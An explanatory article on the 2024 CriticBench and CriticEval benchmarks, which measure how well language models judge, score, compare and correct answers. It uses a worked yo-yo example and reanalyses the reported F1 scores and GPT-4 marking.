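# CriticBench: two 2024 benchmarks of how well language models criticise and correct answers

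## What a critique is, and which benchmarks are called CriticBench

CriticBench is the name of two benchmarks released a day apart in February 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them. These two measure whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can find and correct the faults in an answer. In *CriticBench*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, had models judge whether answers to reasoning problems were correct and then repair them. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), at the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, later renamed their benchmark *CriticEval*. In CriticEval, models also scored answers, explained in writing what was wrong with them, chose between pairs of them and rated critiques from other sources. Both groups tested models from 2023 and early 2024,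 which newer models have long since overtaken.

A critique is a model's judgement of the faults in an answer, and the model that makes it is called the critic. Both groups give self-improvement as a reason for measuring the quality of critiques, meaning that a model finds and corrects faults in its own answers with little or no human help. Lan and colleagues also cite scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. For example, someone who could never read a ten-thousand-line program might still be able to check a critic's claim that one line deletes the wrong file.

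These purposes require different things of a critic. A model revising its own answer may need to know only that something is wrong, and perhaps roughly where, but a human supervisor has to understand the objection and decide whether to believe it.

### The yo-yo question

One wrong answer is enough to show how the kinds of critique differ. Lin and colleagues give an example in their appendix, using a problem from AQuA, a collection of multiple-choice algebra problems. One machine makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and another makes one every 9 minutes. The task is to find how long they take to make ten together. In 36 minutes the faster machine makes six and the slower one makes four, so the correct answer is 36 minutes, option C.

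In its answer to this question, a language model correctly worked out that making ten yo-yos would take the faster machine 60 minutes alone and the slower one 90. It then concluded that the two together would take 120 minutes and finished with "The answer is C) 120." Option C is 36 minutes, and 120 is not among the options. The conclusion also contradicts the model's own working, since two machines together cannot take 120 minutes for a job that one of them finishes in 60.

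The simplest critique is a verdict that an answer is correct or wrong. For the yo-yo answer, the verdict should be "wrong". Lin's group tells the critic to look for problems and end with one of those two words, which a program can compare with the stored label. A critic that called the yo-yo answer wrong because it thought the right option was D would get full credit, even though it had misunderstood the problem.

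Lin and colleagues chose the verdict anyway, mostly for practical reasons. They argue that scoring rules suit particular tasks and do not carry over to others, and that what people value in an answer may change. Somebody also has to validate the scores. Human annotators are expensive, and GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, has errors and biases of its own. If GPT-4 supplied the correct scores, nobody could use them to test GPT-4. Lin and colleagues also argue that for reasoning problems, the most important question is whether the reasoning or the result contains an error.

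A score is a number that rates how good the answer is. CriticEval's annotators rated answers from 1 to 7. Their guide for mathematics allows a score as low as 1 for very serious errors, and a slightly below-average score when the errors are few and minor but the final answer is still wrong. The yo-yo answer has two correct steps and a wrong last step, so perhaps it deserves a 2 or a 3. Reasonable people could disagree about the exact score, but a score shows how bad an answer is, which a verdict of "wrong" does not.

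A written analysis explains what is wrong with an answer and why, so it can show what to fix in a way that a number or a verdict can't. A good one might read: "The times for each machine alone are right, but the machines run side by side, so their rates add up. Together they make 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18 of a yo-yo per minute, which gives ten in 36 minutes. The letter C is right, but the 120 beside it is wrong." CriticEval uses the term "feedback" for a written analysis of one answer together with a score. It is the most useful kind of critique for a human reader, but also the hardest to mark, because a person or a program has to judge whether the objection is sound.

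A comparison is a choice between two answers, with reasons. Suppose a second model had also picked C, after working out that the machines make five yo-yos in 18 minutes and therefore ten in 36. The critic should prefer that answer, but it would have no basis for doing so if it looked only at the letters.

A correction is a revised answer that a model writes after a critique. Here it would say that one machine makes six yo-yos and the other makes four in 36 minutes, which is option C. Lin and colleagues treat critique and correction as separate skills, one of identifying issues and one of proposing changes. Lan and colleagues define critique ability as identifying and rectifying flaws, which includes correction. The difference matters because a model can write a perfect correction without having found the fault, by ignoring the 120 and solving the problem from scratch.

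CriticEval also includes meta-feedback, a score for someone else's feedback. If a critic praised the yo-yo answer on the grounds that C is the right letter, that feedback should get a low score. Anyone deciding whether to trust an AI critic faces the same task.

The discussion so far assumes that the yo-yo answer is wrong, but Lin's group did not settle on that label immediately. A program that compared the chosen letter with the answer key marked it correct. GPT-4 marked it wrong, a human reviewer agreed, and "wrong" became the final label. An examiner who grades only the chosen letter would have accepted the program's label, but a supervisor who plans to rely on the reasoning, perhaps to schedule two machines, needs the human reviewer's. A critic's measured skill therefore depends partly on what the labellers counted as a fault.

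### Three benchmarks with one name

Luo, Lin and colleagues first used the name CriticBench in October 2023, in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, for a benchmark whose labels follow the examiner's rule. Most of them worked at Google. The Lin among them is Zi Lin of UC San Diego, not the Zicheng Lin who led the Tsinghua work. They define critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", which leaves out correction.

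Their benchmark holds 3,234 answers, all written by versions of PaLM-2, a Google language model. Of these, 1,136 answer school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1,082 attempt Python programming exercises from HumanEval, and 1,016 answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Exactly half the answers in each part are right, so a critic guessing at random would score about 50%.

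Luo's group wanted answers that were hard to judge, and went to some length to find them. They sampled 64 answers to each arithmetic and TruthfulQA question and 100 to each programming exercise, about 780,000 in all. For the wrong half they looked for convincing mistakes. In arithmetic and TruthfulQA that meant answers ending in the most common wrong result. In programming it meant code that passed as many of the automatic tests as possible and still failed at least one. They then kept questions of middling difficulty, using a ratio they call the correctness rate:

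$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{number of sampled answers that are right}}{\text{number that share the most common wrong result}}$$

If 30 of the 64 answers are right and 24 agree on the same wrong number, CR is 1.25. For arithmetic, the group kept questions with a CR between roughly 0.35 and 1.41, where the model's answers were close to evenly split between the right answer and the most common wrong one. Code has no most common wrong result to count, so for code they used the ratio of right to wrong answers and removed only the easier exercises.

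Luo and colleagues labelled an arithmetic answer by its final number, a TruthfulQA answer by the option chosen, and a program by whether it passed its tests. Under that rule, the yo-yo answer would have counted as correct because it gave the correct letter. They knew about such false positives and favoured answers with more reasoning steps partly to reduce them.

The critic is given a few worked examples and writes out an analysis before giving its judgement. Only the judgement is marked. It is used as a proxy for the quality of the analysis because earlier work found that sound reasoning and correct final answers go together. That is probably fair on average, but a correct judgement is weak evidence that the analysis in any single critique is sound, which matters to a human supervisor reading critiques one at a time.

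On arithmetic and TruthfulQA, models of medium size or smaller did about as well as random guessing. The largest PaLM-2 model reached 54.14% accuracy on code, though the researchers point out that even expert programmers find it hard to judge code without running it. Critics were also less accurate on questions where the answering model was less certain, which is where a critique would be most useful.

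Luo's group was especially interested in self-critique, where a model judges its own answers. If this works, a model could improve itself with very little human involvement, which the group notes is promising but also raises concerns about reduced human oversight. One reason to doubt that it can work is that a model able to see a flaw in its answer should have avoided it in the first place.

Their own data suggest that this argument is half right. Larger PaLM-2 models were better at judging their own answers on arithmetic, but models of every size stayed near chance on TruthfulQA. The group guesses that wrong arithmetic answers come mostly from slips, which a model can catch on a second look, while wrong TruthfulQA answers come from false beliefs, which the model still holds when it checks. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

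Luo and colleagues also tested whether self-critique could improve a model's answers. The model sampled many answers to an arithmetic question and, where they disagreed enough, threw out the ones it judged wrong before taking a majority vote. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 83.5% to 84.0%, PaLM-2's from 91.3% to 92.7% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. They report that errors fell by 9.55% on average, but PaLM-2's 16% pulls that average up, and ChatGPT's errors fell by only 3%.

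Two more benchmarks took the name four months later. Lan and colleagues posted *CriticBench: Evaluating Large Language Models as Critic* on 21 February 2024, and Lin and colleagues posted *CriticBench: Benchmarking LLMs for Critique-Correct Reasoning* the next day. For some months, three different benchmarks had the same name. Lan and colleagues had changed their title to *CriticEval* by the version of 20 October 2024, and the paper appeared under that title at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Lin and colleagues kept the name CriticBench when they published in August 2024 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the companion volume to the association's annual meeting.

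The name CriticBench remained ambiguous after the renaming. CriticEval's own table of rival benchmarks has two rows labelled CriticBench, distinguished by reference number, size and other details. When a later paper uses the name alone, readers can usually tell which benchmark it means from the details. PaLM-2 answers and plain accuracy indicate Luo's, fifteen datasets and an F1 score indicate Lin's, and meta-feedback indicates Lan's, whichever title is used.

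### Lin's CriticBench and CriticEval side by side

Lin's group scores verdicts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers a critic calls wrong that really are wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong answers that it catches. A critic that calls every answer wrong has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that calls an answer wrong only when it is certain tends to have high precision but poor recall.

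Lan and colleagues class their answers as low quality, medium quality, high quality or correct, rather than just right or wrong. To mark written critiques, they have GPT-4 compare each one with a reference critique that GPT-4 drafted and people revised.

The two sizes in the table count different things. Lin's 3,825 items are answers for a critic to judge. CriticEval's 3,608 are written critiques that human annotators checked, and 1,010 of them are in the test set. CriticEval has another 2,892 items where the response is a number or a choice rather than prose.

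| | Lin's CriticBench | CriticEval |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic must produce | A verdict, then a correction | Feedback (written analysis and score), comparisons, corrections, meta-feedback |
| Tasks | Mathematics, commonsense questions, symbolic puzzles, code, and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects | Translation, chat, question answering, summaries, harmlessness, mathematics in words or by program, code with or without the results of running it |
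| How it is marked | F1 score for verdicts; share of right answers for corrections | Agreement with human scores and choices; GPT-4 with a reference critique for written work; share of right answers for corrections in mathematics and code |
| Size | 3,825 answers | 3,608 written critiques |

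## Lin et al.: judging answers right or wrong, then correcting them

Lin and colleagues took their questions from 15 existing datasets so they could compare how well a model judges an answer with how well it answers the same question. Of the 3,825 items, 1,304 are mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level. Another 1,129 are classed as commonsense, though many are closer to trivia, such as which Florida county a certain highway runs through. The 646 symbolic items ask about dates, small tables or the positions of coloured objects, and 464 items are short Python programs. The remaining 282, which the researchers call algorithmic tasks, involve counting the objects in a list or repeating a phrase under rules such as dropping the words that begin with a vowel on odd-numbered repeats.

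### Making the answers and the labels

Eight models wrote the answers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and three sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on LLaMA. Lin's group removed answers without valid reasoning, including one that kept repeating the same subtraction, and sampled randomly from the rest. Their benchmark can therefore include both obvious mistakes by small models and subtle ones by GPT-4, whereas Luo's group looked for convincing mistakes.

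A program first labelled each answer by comparing its result with the key or, for code, by running tests. GPT-4 then judged the answer again, and people settled the disagreements. This review changed some labels from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The program had rejected "Polk County" because the key read "polk", and the reviewers marked it right. The program had also accepted a Python function that was supposed to keep only words whose length is a prime number. The function checked only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would have dropped an eleven-letter word, but none of the tests contained one. The reviewers marked the function wrong, as they had the yo-yo answer.

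*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark for finding the first faulty step in a mathematical solution, criticises Lin's CriticBench for labelling only final answers. That is a little unfair, given the reviewers' treatment of the yo-yo answer, but the labels don't show where an error lies. Zheng's data also suggest how much an answer key can miss. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for school arithmetic problems, 18.8% for problems from the MATH dataset, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

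Lin's benchmark includes 500 answers to MATH problems, so its labels depend a good deal on GPT-4's second check. If GPT-4 and the program both missed a fault, the case would not have gone to a reviewer as a disagreement. Lin's group also made some manual checks and found a date question with no correct option. GPT-4 was also one of the critics they tested, so the labels it helped produce may slightly inflate its score.

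### Generate, critique, correct

In the first stage, a model answers the questions itself, reasoning step by step. In the second, it judges the fixed set of 3,825 answers. In the third, it receives the question, the answer and its own critique, and writes a correction. The scores for the first and third stages are the percentage of answers that are right. The correction score covers all the answers, including the 48.37% that were already right, so a model that copied every answer unchanged would score 48.37.

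Lin and colleagues tried three critique prompts from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and adapted the most effective one. Their answer-only prompt asks the model to identify problems in an answer and give a verdict. A second version asks for a written analysis before the verdict. Both are zero-shot, meaning they contain no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, four of them for school arithmetic. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, received only the few-shot prompt.

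The zero-shot prompts also tell the model to find problems with "your previous answer", even though another model usually wrote it. The few-shot prompt asks more neutrally whether "the above answer" is correct, and this difference in wording could matter.

The researchers also ran corrections in an oracle setting, where the model revises only answers already known to be wrong. It can't spoil a right answer, so its score can't fall below 48.37. Huang and colleagues had already shown how much this protection matters. In their tests, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75.8% of the questions in CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When they used the answer key to stop it from revising right answers, self-correction raised that to 89.7%. Without the key, one round of self-correction lowered it to 38.1%. As they point out, somebody who already has the key has little reason to ask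 a model. Oracle scores are still useful for measuring how well a model repairs wrong answers, separately from how well it notices them.

### What the F1 score rewards

The F1 score combines a critic's precision $P$ and its recall $R$ in spotting wrong answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the benchmark, 51.63% of the answers are wrong. A critic that flips a coin will call half of them wrong, with a precision of 0.5163 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 50.8%. Lin and colleagues use this as their baseline. They don't consider a critic that calls every answer wrong. Its precision is also 0.5163, but its recall is 1. Arithmetic from the paper's own error rate gives:

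$$F_1 = \frac{2(0.5163)}{1.5163} = 68.1\%$$

This critic can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, yet it outscores nearly every model in the study. Only GPT-4 beat it consistently. GPT-3.5 managed it under the answer-only prompt, with 69.94, and LLaMA-2-70b chat came close under the same prompt with 67.64. (The 70b means 70 billion parameters, a measure of model size.)

F1 also penalises critics that rarely object. Under the answer-only prompt, Vicuna-13b called 22.04% of the answers wrong and scored 40.99. When the prompt asked for an analysis first, it called only 4.8% wrong and scored 11.84. Lin's group suspect that the model had too little training on critique to cope without examples. The percentages and F1 scores imply that its precision was about 69% under the first prompt and 70% under the second, while its recall fell from about 29% to 6%. So its objections were about as reliable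 under the second prompt as under the first, and more reliable than a coin's, despite the much lower F1.

Zheng and colleagues define F1 differently, as the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracies on wrong and right answers. A critic that calls every answer wrong scores zero because its accuracy on right answers is zero. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains one model to reason and criticise its own steps, uses a similar balance because correct cases often dominate its data.

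Lin's group chose F1 to handle uneven classes and to avoid relying on another model as the grader. The balanced score would have done both just as well. It also fits their practical argument for right-or-wrong verdicts, since it needs no labels beyond the ones they already had. They themselves call for more nuanced measures.

### How the models did

Fifteen of the 17 models went through all three stages. The table gives ten of them, with scores in per cent.

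| Model | Answering | Critique F1, answer-only prompt | Critique F1, few-shot | Correction, few-shot | Correction, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.33 | 81.62 | 86.04 | 69.96 | 74.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 69.94 | 59.88 | 51.24 | 61.22 |
| Mixtral-8×7b instruct | 60.03 | 33.36 | 53.67 | 51.32 | 56.44 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 55.53 | – | 52.48 | 46.93 | 55.35 |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 51.53 | 67.64 | 59.92 | 44.84 | 55.66 |
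| LLaMA-2-13b | 39.37 | – | 32.47 | 45.78 | 50.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13b chat | 41.67 | 58.41 | 47.79 | 41.67 | 52.34 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 31.66 | – | 41.33 | 42.27 | 51.01 |
| LLaMA-2-7b chat | 34.22 | 60.47 | 42.31 | 38.51 | 51.87 |
| Phi-2 | 45.23 | 39.04 | 25.78 | 45.39 | 51.22 |

With few-shot prompts, GPT-4's corrections raised accuracy from 48.37% to 69.96%, far more than any other model's. GPT-3.5 and the two versions of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, raised it by three percentage points or less. The other eleven models' corrections lowered accuracy.

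Models often failed to correct answers even in the oracle setting, where they revised only the wrong ones. GPT-4 corrected about 51% of these, GPT-3.5 about 25%, and the average model 13%. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70b chat scored slightly higher in this setting than when answering from scratch, although Lin and colleagues say the more advanced models did worse. Every model's oracle score, however, includes 48.37 points for answers that were already right.

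The researchers also conclude that few-shot prompts are always the better choice. All ten models with both scores did better at correction when given examples, but only five of them did better at critique, and GPT-3.5 lost ten points there. Perhaps the answer-only prompt, which asks for problems, made some models object to almost everything and so pushed their scores towards 68.1. Lin's group give the rate of objections only for Vicuna-13b, so this remains a guess. Examples also had mixed effects in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether critics can find errors in reasoning about sound recordings. They changed the scores of 11 critics by between −9.0 and +12.4 points.

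### Checking the findings against the tables

Lin and colleagues report that critique ability rises linearly with the ability to answer questions, and their results broadly support this. Across the 15 models, the correlation between answering accuracy and few-shot F1 is about 0.80, or 0.67 without GPT-4. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, is the clearest exception. It answered questions better than any LLaMA-2 family model below 70b, but had the worst few-shot critique score of any model. The researchers suspect this is because its training data concentrated on reasoning and knowledge.

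Lin et al. go further and say that models' abilities to answer questions and to judge answers improve at nearly the same rate, using a plot with a diagonal for equal scores. This is harder to accept, because one axis is accuracy and the other is F1. A model that judges by flipping a coin gets an F1 of 50.8 however well it answers questions, so a point above the diagonal doesn't mean that a model judges better than it answers.

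The same problem affects their claim about types of task. They say that models are weak critics on tasks that depend on detail (the algorithmic and symbolic ones), and that models critique better than they answer in mathematics and code. But the share of wrong answers differs between domains, and F1 changes with that share. The next table shows the F1 that two trivial critics would get in each domain, beside the few-shot results.

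| Domain | Answers that are wrong | Coin flip | Everything called wrong | Average of 15 models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.5% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 48.3 | 92.6 |
| Commonsense | 44.0% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic | 34.5% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 90.8 |
| Code | 62.9% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 49.2 | 91.4 |
| Algorithmic | 34.0% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 63.5 |

The claim holds for algorithmic tasks, where the average model scored 26.8 and a coin flip would score 40.5. Vicuna-7b scored 2.04 on these tasks, so it caught almost none of the wrong answers. The opposite is true for symbolic tasks, where the average model beat a coin flip by nearly nine points. In mathematics and code, where models are supposedly good at critique, the average model scored below a coin flip. Some of that shortfall may come from reluctance to call answers wrong, as with Vicuna-13b, but it isn't evidence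 that models critique well in these areas.

Their related claim, that logic-heavy tasks are easier to correct, has more support among the strong models. GPT-3.5 raised the accuracy of the code answers by almost 25 points and of the mathematics answers by about 8. On algorithmic tasks it lowered accuracy from 65.96% to 58.16%, even though it answered 90.43% of those questions correctly itself. But averaged over all the models, corrections helped slightly more in mathematics than in code, and commonsense did worst, losing more than 12 points. This may be because, as Huang and colleagues suggest, the false options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a request to reconsider can push a model towards one of them.

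The domain results also cast doubt on a finding about critique training. Auto-J and UltraCM, two 13-billion-parameter models trained as critics, were tested only on critique and scored 65.29 and 61.11. Both beat GPT-3.5's few-shot score, which Lin's group take as proof that such training works, but neither reached GPT-3.5's answer-only score or the 68.1 that comes from calling every answer wrong.

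*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) includes a zero-shot rerun in which Auto-J scored 67.41. In every domain except commonsense, its score was within two points of the score for calling every answer wrong. Auto-J seems to object to nearly everything, though only its rate of objections could confirm this. The rerun's results for InternLM2, a 7-billion-parameter model, are better evidence for critique training. Its score rose from 24.71 to 75.15 after training on critiques that several models had helped to write, and in all five domains it beat the score for calling every answer wrong.

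LLaMA-2's chat models, unlike its base models, were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers. Lin and colleagues say that RLHF consistently improves both critique and correction. The chat models did score higher on few-shot critique at all three sizes, but on correction they beat the base models only in the oracle setting, by at most 1.5 points. Outside that setting, they corrected worse than the base models at every size, by between two and four points. Correction by the 7b chat model left accuracy almost ten points below the starting level, so the model must have changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

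### Knowing the answer and judging it

Lin's group also checked which of the three stages each model got right on each question. The models sometimes answered a question correctly and produced a right correction, yet misjudged whether the answer they were given was right. Larger models were more consistent across the stages, but none was fully consistent.

On algorithmic tasks, GPT-4 answered 94.68% of the questions correctly but had an F1 of only 63.51 when judging answers. Its F1 would have been above 90 if it had ignored the reasoning it was given, solved each problem again and marked every answer that differed from its own as wrong, assuming the labels are based on the final answers. Reading somebody else's answer seems to have kept the model from using knowledge it had.

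On many questions, the models got only the verdict right. The researchers also infer from this that models have considerable knowledge that they fail to express when answering or correcting. Some of these correct verdicts may be luck, because a verdict has only two possible values. A guessed verdict will be right about half the time, while a guessed number or program will almost never be right.

Finally, Lin and colleagues compared how well models judge each other's answers and their own. For each model's answers, they set that model's F1 as a critic to zero and plotted the other critics relative to it, so a positive number means another critic judged the answers better than the model that wrote them. Stronger models were generally better critics, but some weaker models came close to a stronger model's self-critique or exceeded it. UltraCM, for example, nearly matched GPT-4 on GPT-4's answers.

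The plot doesn't show what score each zero stands for, so a critic may look good only because the other model judges itself badly. The researchers also observe that weak models' answers are easier to judge, possibly because their errors are more obvious. Differences in error rates could produce the same pattern, since a critic that flips a coin gets an F1 of 58 when 70% of the answers are wrong, but 33 when 25% are wrong. The researchers also conclude that weaker models can sometimes *correct* a stronger model's answers better than that model can, but their comparison covers only judgments of whether answers are right or wrong.

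The basic observation about self-critique has held up better. In *AudioProcessBench*, only two critics judged their own reasoning better than other models' reasoning, and most of the stronger reasoning models judged their own worse.

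## Lan et al.: scoring, comparing, correcting and judging other critiques

CriticEval also scores the critic's explanation, which Lin's benchmark does not do. CriticEval's four parts are feedback, comparison, correction and meta-feedback. In the correction part, a model revises a flawed answer after reading feedback on it. Lan and colleagues left written meta-feedback for future work because it is complex.

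### The tasks, the answers and the reference critiques

Five of the nine tasks mainly involve language, and the other four involve mathematics or code. One of the language tasks is harmlessness, where a good answer avoids helping with anything dangerous or abusive. Each task has about 100 questions from the test sets of existing datasets. For mathematics and code, Lan and colleagues kept only questions that some models with 70 billion parameters had failed.

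Models of different sizes wrote the answers. GPT-4 proposed a quality score for each one, people reviewed and adjusted the scores, and the researchers picked answers of low, medium and high quality. They also added correct answers, except in the coding task where the critic sees the result of running the program, because that result would reveal that the answer was correct. A high-quality answer can still contain a mistake. One chat answer rated 5 out of 7 recommends "In the Mood" as music from the 1920s, but Glenn Miller recorded it in 1939.

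GPT-4-turbo received the right answers when it drafted the reference critiques for mathematics and code, because these tasks had proved hard to critique. Human reviewers then removed any direct mention of those answers. In the benchmark's first version, people revised 25% of the feedback, 35% of the comparisons and 48% of the corrections, so about three quarters of the reference feedback was exactly as GPT-4 wrote it. The published costs imply roughly eight minutes of paid human time per item, which is little time to find a subtle error in a program.

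### Marking scores, choices and corrections

For feedback and meta-feedback, CriticEval measures how well the model's scores agree with people's using Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the model and people rank the answers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. Lan and colleagues multiply it by 100. Only the order counts, so a critic that gave 2, 3 and 4 to answers that people rated 5, 6 and 7 would get 100 despite being far too harsh.

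When comparing two answers, many models favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. The researchers therefore present each pair in both orders and give credit only if the critic picks the right answer both times. A critic that always chose the first answer would score zero, and one that chose at random between the two would average 25%. The example prompt also lets the critic say that neither answer is significantly better, which never earns credit. Six of the 13 models in the main results scored below 25%.

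Corrections in mathematics and code get a pass rate, the percentage that match the known answer or pass the tests. An overall score then averages the four parts, after moving the two correlations from a scale of −100 to 100 onto one of 0 to 100. For GPT-4-turbo, with feedback, correction, comparison and meta-feedback in that order, this gives:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{63.54+100}{2}+69.67+57.33+\frac{62.90+100}{2}\right)\approx 72.55$$

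A correlation of zero still gets 50 points on a part. A critic that scored answers and made comparisons at random, and never corrected anything, would get an overall score of about 31. The lowest overall score of any model tested was 32.12, so a score in the thirties indicates almost no ability.

### GPT-4 as the marker of written critiques

GPT-4 scores a model's written critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique, whose score is fixed at 8. It must explain how the two compare before giving a score, and it may go above 8 if it rates the model's critique as better than the reference.

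The reference can greatly change the score. In one example, a user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and a model replied with an endless list of vegetables. A critic said only that the recipe for koldskål was not provided. GPT-4 gave this feedback an 8 without a reference and a 2 with one, because the reference also covered the wrong ingredients, the repetition and the missing instructions.

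Lan and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with those of human markers. The correlation was 66.18 when GPT-4 saw the reference critiques and 47.26 when it didn't, compared with 79.03 between people. References help, but GPT-4 still falls well short of a human marker, which the researchers list among the benchmark's limitations. They also found that feedback with higher marks led to better revisions. This is probably the more important check, since feedback is meant to improve answers.

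GPT-4's marks are harder to reconcile with a further test, in which people wrote critiques for the test set. GPT-4 marked these well below GPT-4-turbo's, at 5.61 against 7.84 for feedback and 5.22 against 7.89 for comparisons. Yet the same people beat GPT-4-turbo on every measure that didn't depend on GPT-4's marking. Their scores for answers had a correlation of 67.69, against 63.54 for GPT-4-turbo. They got 60.67% of comparisons right, against 57.33%, and 75.69% of their corrections passed, against 69.67%.

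The researchers explain that people wrote briefly and generally, left out problems and suggestions, and sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, but made fewer mistakes in what they did write. Their breakdown of failures supports the point about omissions. Missed problems and missing or poor suggestions made up 46% of the failures in human feedback and 37% of those in GPT-4-turbo's. But these are shares of each critic's own failures, so we can't tell from them who made fewer mistakes in total.

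The marks seem to favour thoroughness, at least when the reference is thorough. The researchers checked for a bias towards length and found almost no relation between the average length of a model's critiques and its average mark. But that check compares models, so it could miss a penalty for short critiques that are correct. GPT-4 may also give higher marks to critiques that resemble its own, and most of the references began as its drafts. The published results aren't enough to separate these explanations.

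### How the models did

Lan and colleagues tested 35 models. The table gives eight of them. The written score averages GPT-4's marks for feedback, comparison and correction.

| Model | Written, overall (1–10) | Feedback, correlation | Comparison, % | Correction, % | Meta-feedback, correlation | Overall of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.81 | 63.54 | 57.33 | 69.67 | 62.90 | 72.55 |
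| Claude-instant-1 | 6.45 | 42.78 | 44.89 | 50.00 | 38.89 | 58.93 |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.20 | 58.61 | 44.67 | 50.50 | 3.95 | 56.61 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 6.01 | 42.64 | 44.00 | 54.67 | 27.86 | 58.48 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.89 | 51.44 | 40.67 | 64.00 | 28.71 | 60.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.75 | 51.00 | 43.78 | 43.34 | 26.66 | 56.49 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 5.06 | 32.79 | 21.11 | 42.34 | 28.32 | 48.50 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 4.63 | −8.09 | 5.33 | 32.33 | 11.73 | 34.87 |

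GPT-4-turbo has the best overall scores, but its lead is less certain than they suggest. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did better at scoring answers (69.35) and slightly better at comparing them (58.00). GLM-4 and Qwen-Max also got higher marks for written corrections. GPT-4-turbo's clearest advantage is in written feedback and written comparisons, where it drafted the references and GPT-4 did the marking.

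Larger models in the same family were generally better critics. Worked examples lowered performance in the two models for which the researchers report results. On the development set, which is separate from the test set in the table, InternLM2-20B's correlation for feedback fell from 69.86 with no examples to 61.72 with five. Lin's group recommended examples for verdicts, but that advice doesn't carry over to scores. Every model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and the researchers note that other methods might have improved some models' results.

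Mathematics and code were the hardest tasks to critique. In the first version's results, written feedback received an average mark of 3.19 on the four mathematics and code tasks and 4.92 on the five language tasks. The score for comparisons was 11.36% on the mathematics and code tasks and 27.00% on the language tasks. Showing models the result of running a program slightly raised the average mark for feedback on code, from 2.77 to 3.07.

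Meta-feedback showed the opposite pattern. The average correlation with human scores was 23.06 on mathematics and code but only 3.12 on the language tasks, which is hardly better than guessing. Models see the reference critique during this task, and a reference that names a specific bug may be easier to check against than one about the tone of a translation. The task is also very similar to GPT-4's own marking, so most of the models tested could not have replaced GPT-4 as marker.

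Models trained specially as critics had mixed results. Lan and colleagues repeat a claim from earlier work that training a 13-billion-parameter model on GPT-4's critiques can make it better than Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is about five times the size. For feedback, only Auto-J beat the larger model on both measures, and the margins were small (4.21 against 4.12 for written feedback, and 36.05 against 32.79 for correlation). UltraCM tied with Llama-2-70B-Chat on written feedback and did worse on correlation, with 21.51. Both critic models were much better than Llama-2-70B-Chat at picking the better answer in comparisons, but Llama-2-70B-Chat is a weak baseline. InternLM2-7B, a general model about half the size of the two critic models, beat them on both feedback measures.

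Auto-J's written feedback scored an average of 4.87 on low-quality answers but only 3.10 on correct ones, the second-lowest score for correct answers among 33 models. This is also consistent with its results on Lin's benchmark, which suggested that it criticises nearly every answer.

### The faults that critics miss

High-quality answers were harder to critique than low-quality ones. GPT-4-turbo's written feedback averaged 8.39 on low-quality answers and 7.86 on high-quality ones. The average gap across all 33 models was smaller, and 12 of them showed the reverse, but all 12 were weak critics. Every model whose feedback averaged above 4.2 did worse on the high-quality answers, though one by only 0.05.

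To explain this, the researchers had annotators sort the errors in the answers into three types. Obvious errors include spelling mistakes, basic arithmetic slips and code that won't run. Complex errors include faulty deductions, omitted steps and the wrong algorithm. Subtle errors include a mistranslated idiom, an ignored constraint and code that fails in an unusual case. Lan, Zhang and colleagues report that critics handle obvious errors well and often miss subtle ones, which are common in high-quality answers. Complex errors are the hardest to correct, while subtle ones are easier once someone has pointed them out.

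This is a problem for a supervisor who wants help checking a strong model's work, which will already be free of most obvious errors. The "In the Mood" answer is a mild example. Qwen-72B-Chat called both of its suggestions good examples of 1920s music and proposed adding more context about them. GPT-4 gave this feedback a 2, and it would have made a reader more confident in a wrong answer.

Written feedback most often failed by missing an error or not suggesting a useful change. Comparisons most often lacked a proper analysis of how the two answers differed. Of all the answer qualities, GPT-4-turbo's critiques received their lowest average mark, 6.07, on correct answers. It may have been looking for faults that weren't there.

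### Whose feedback the corrections use

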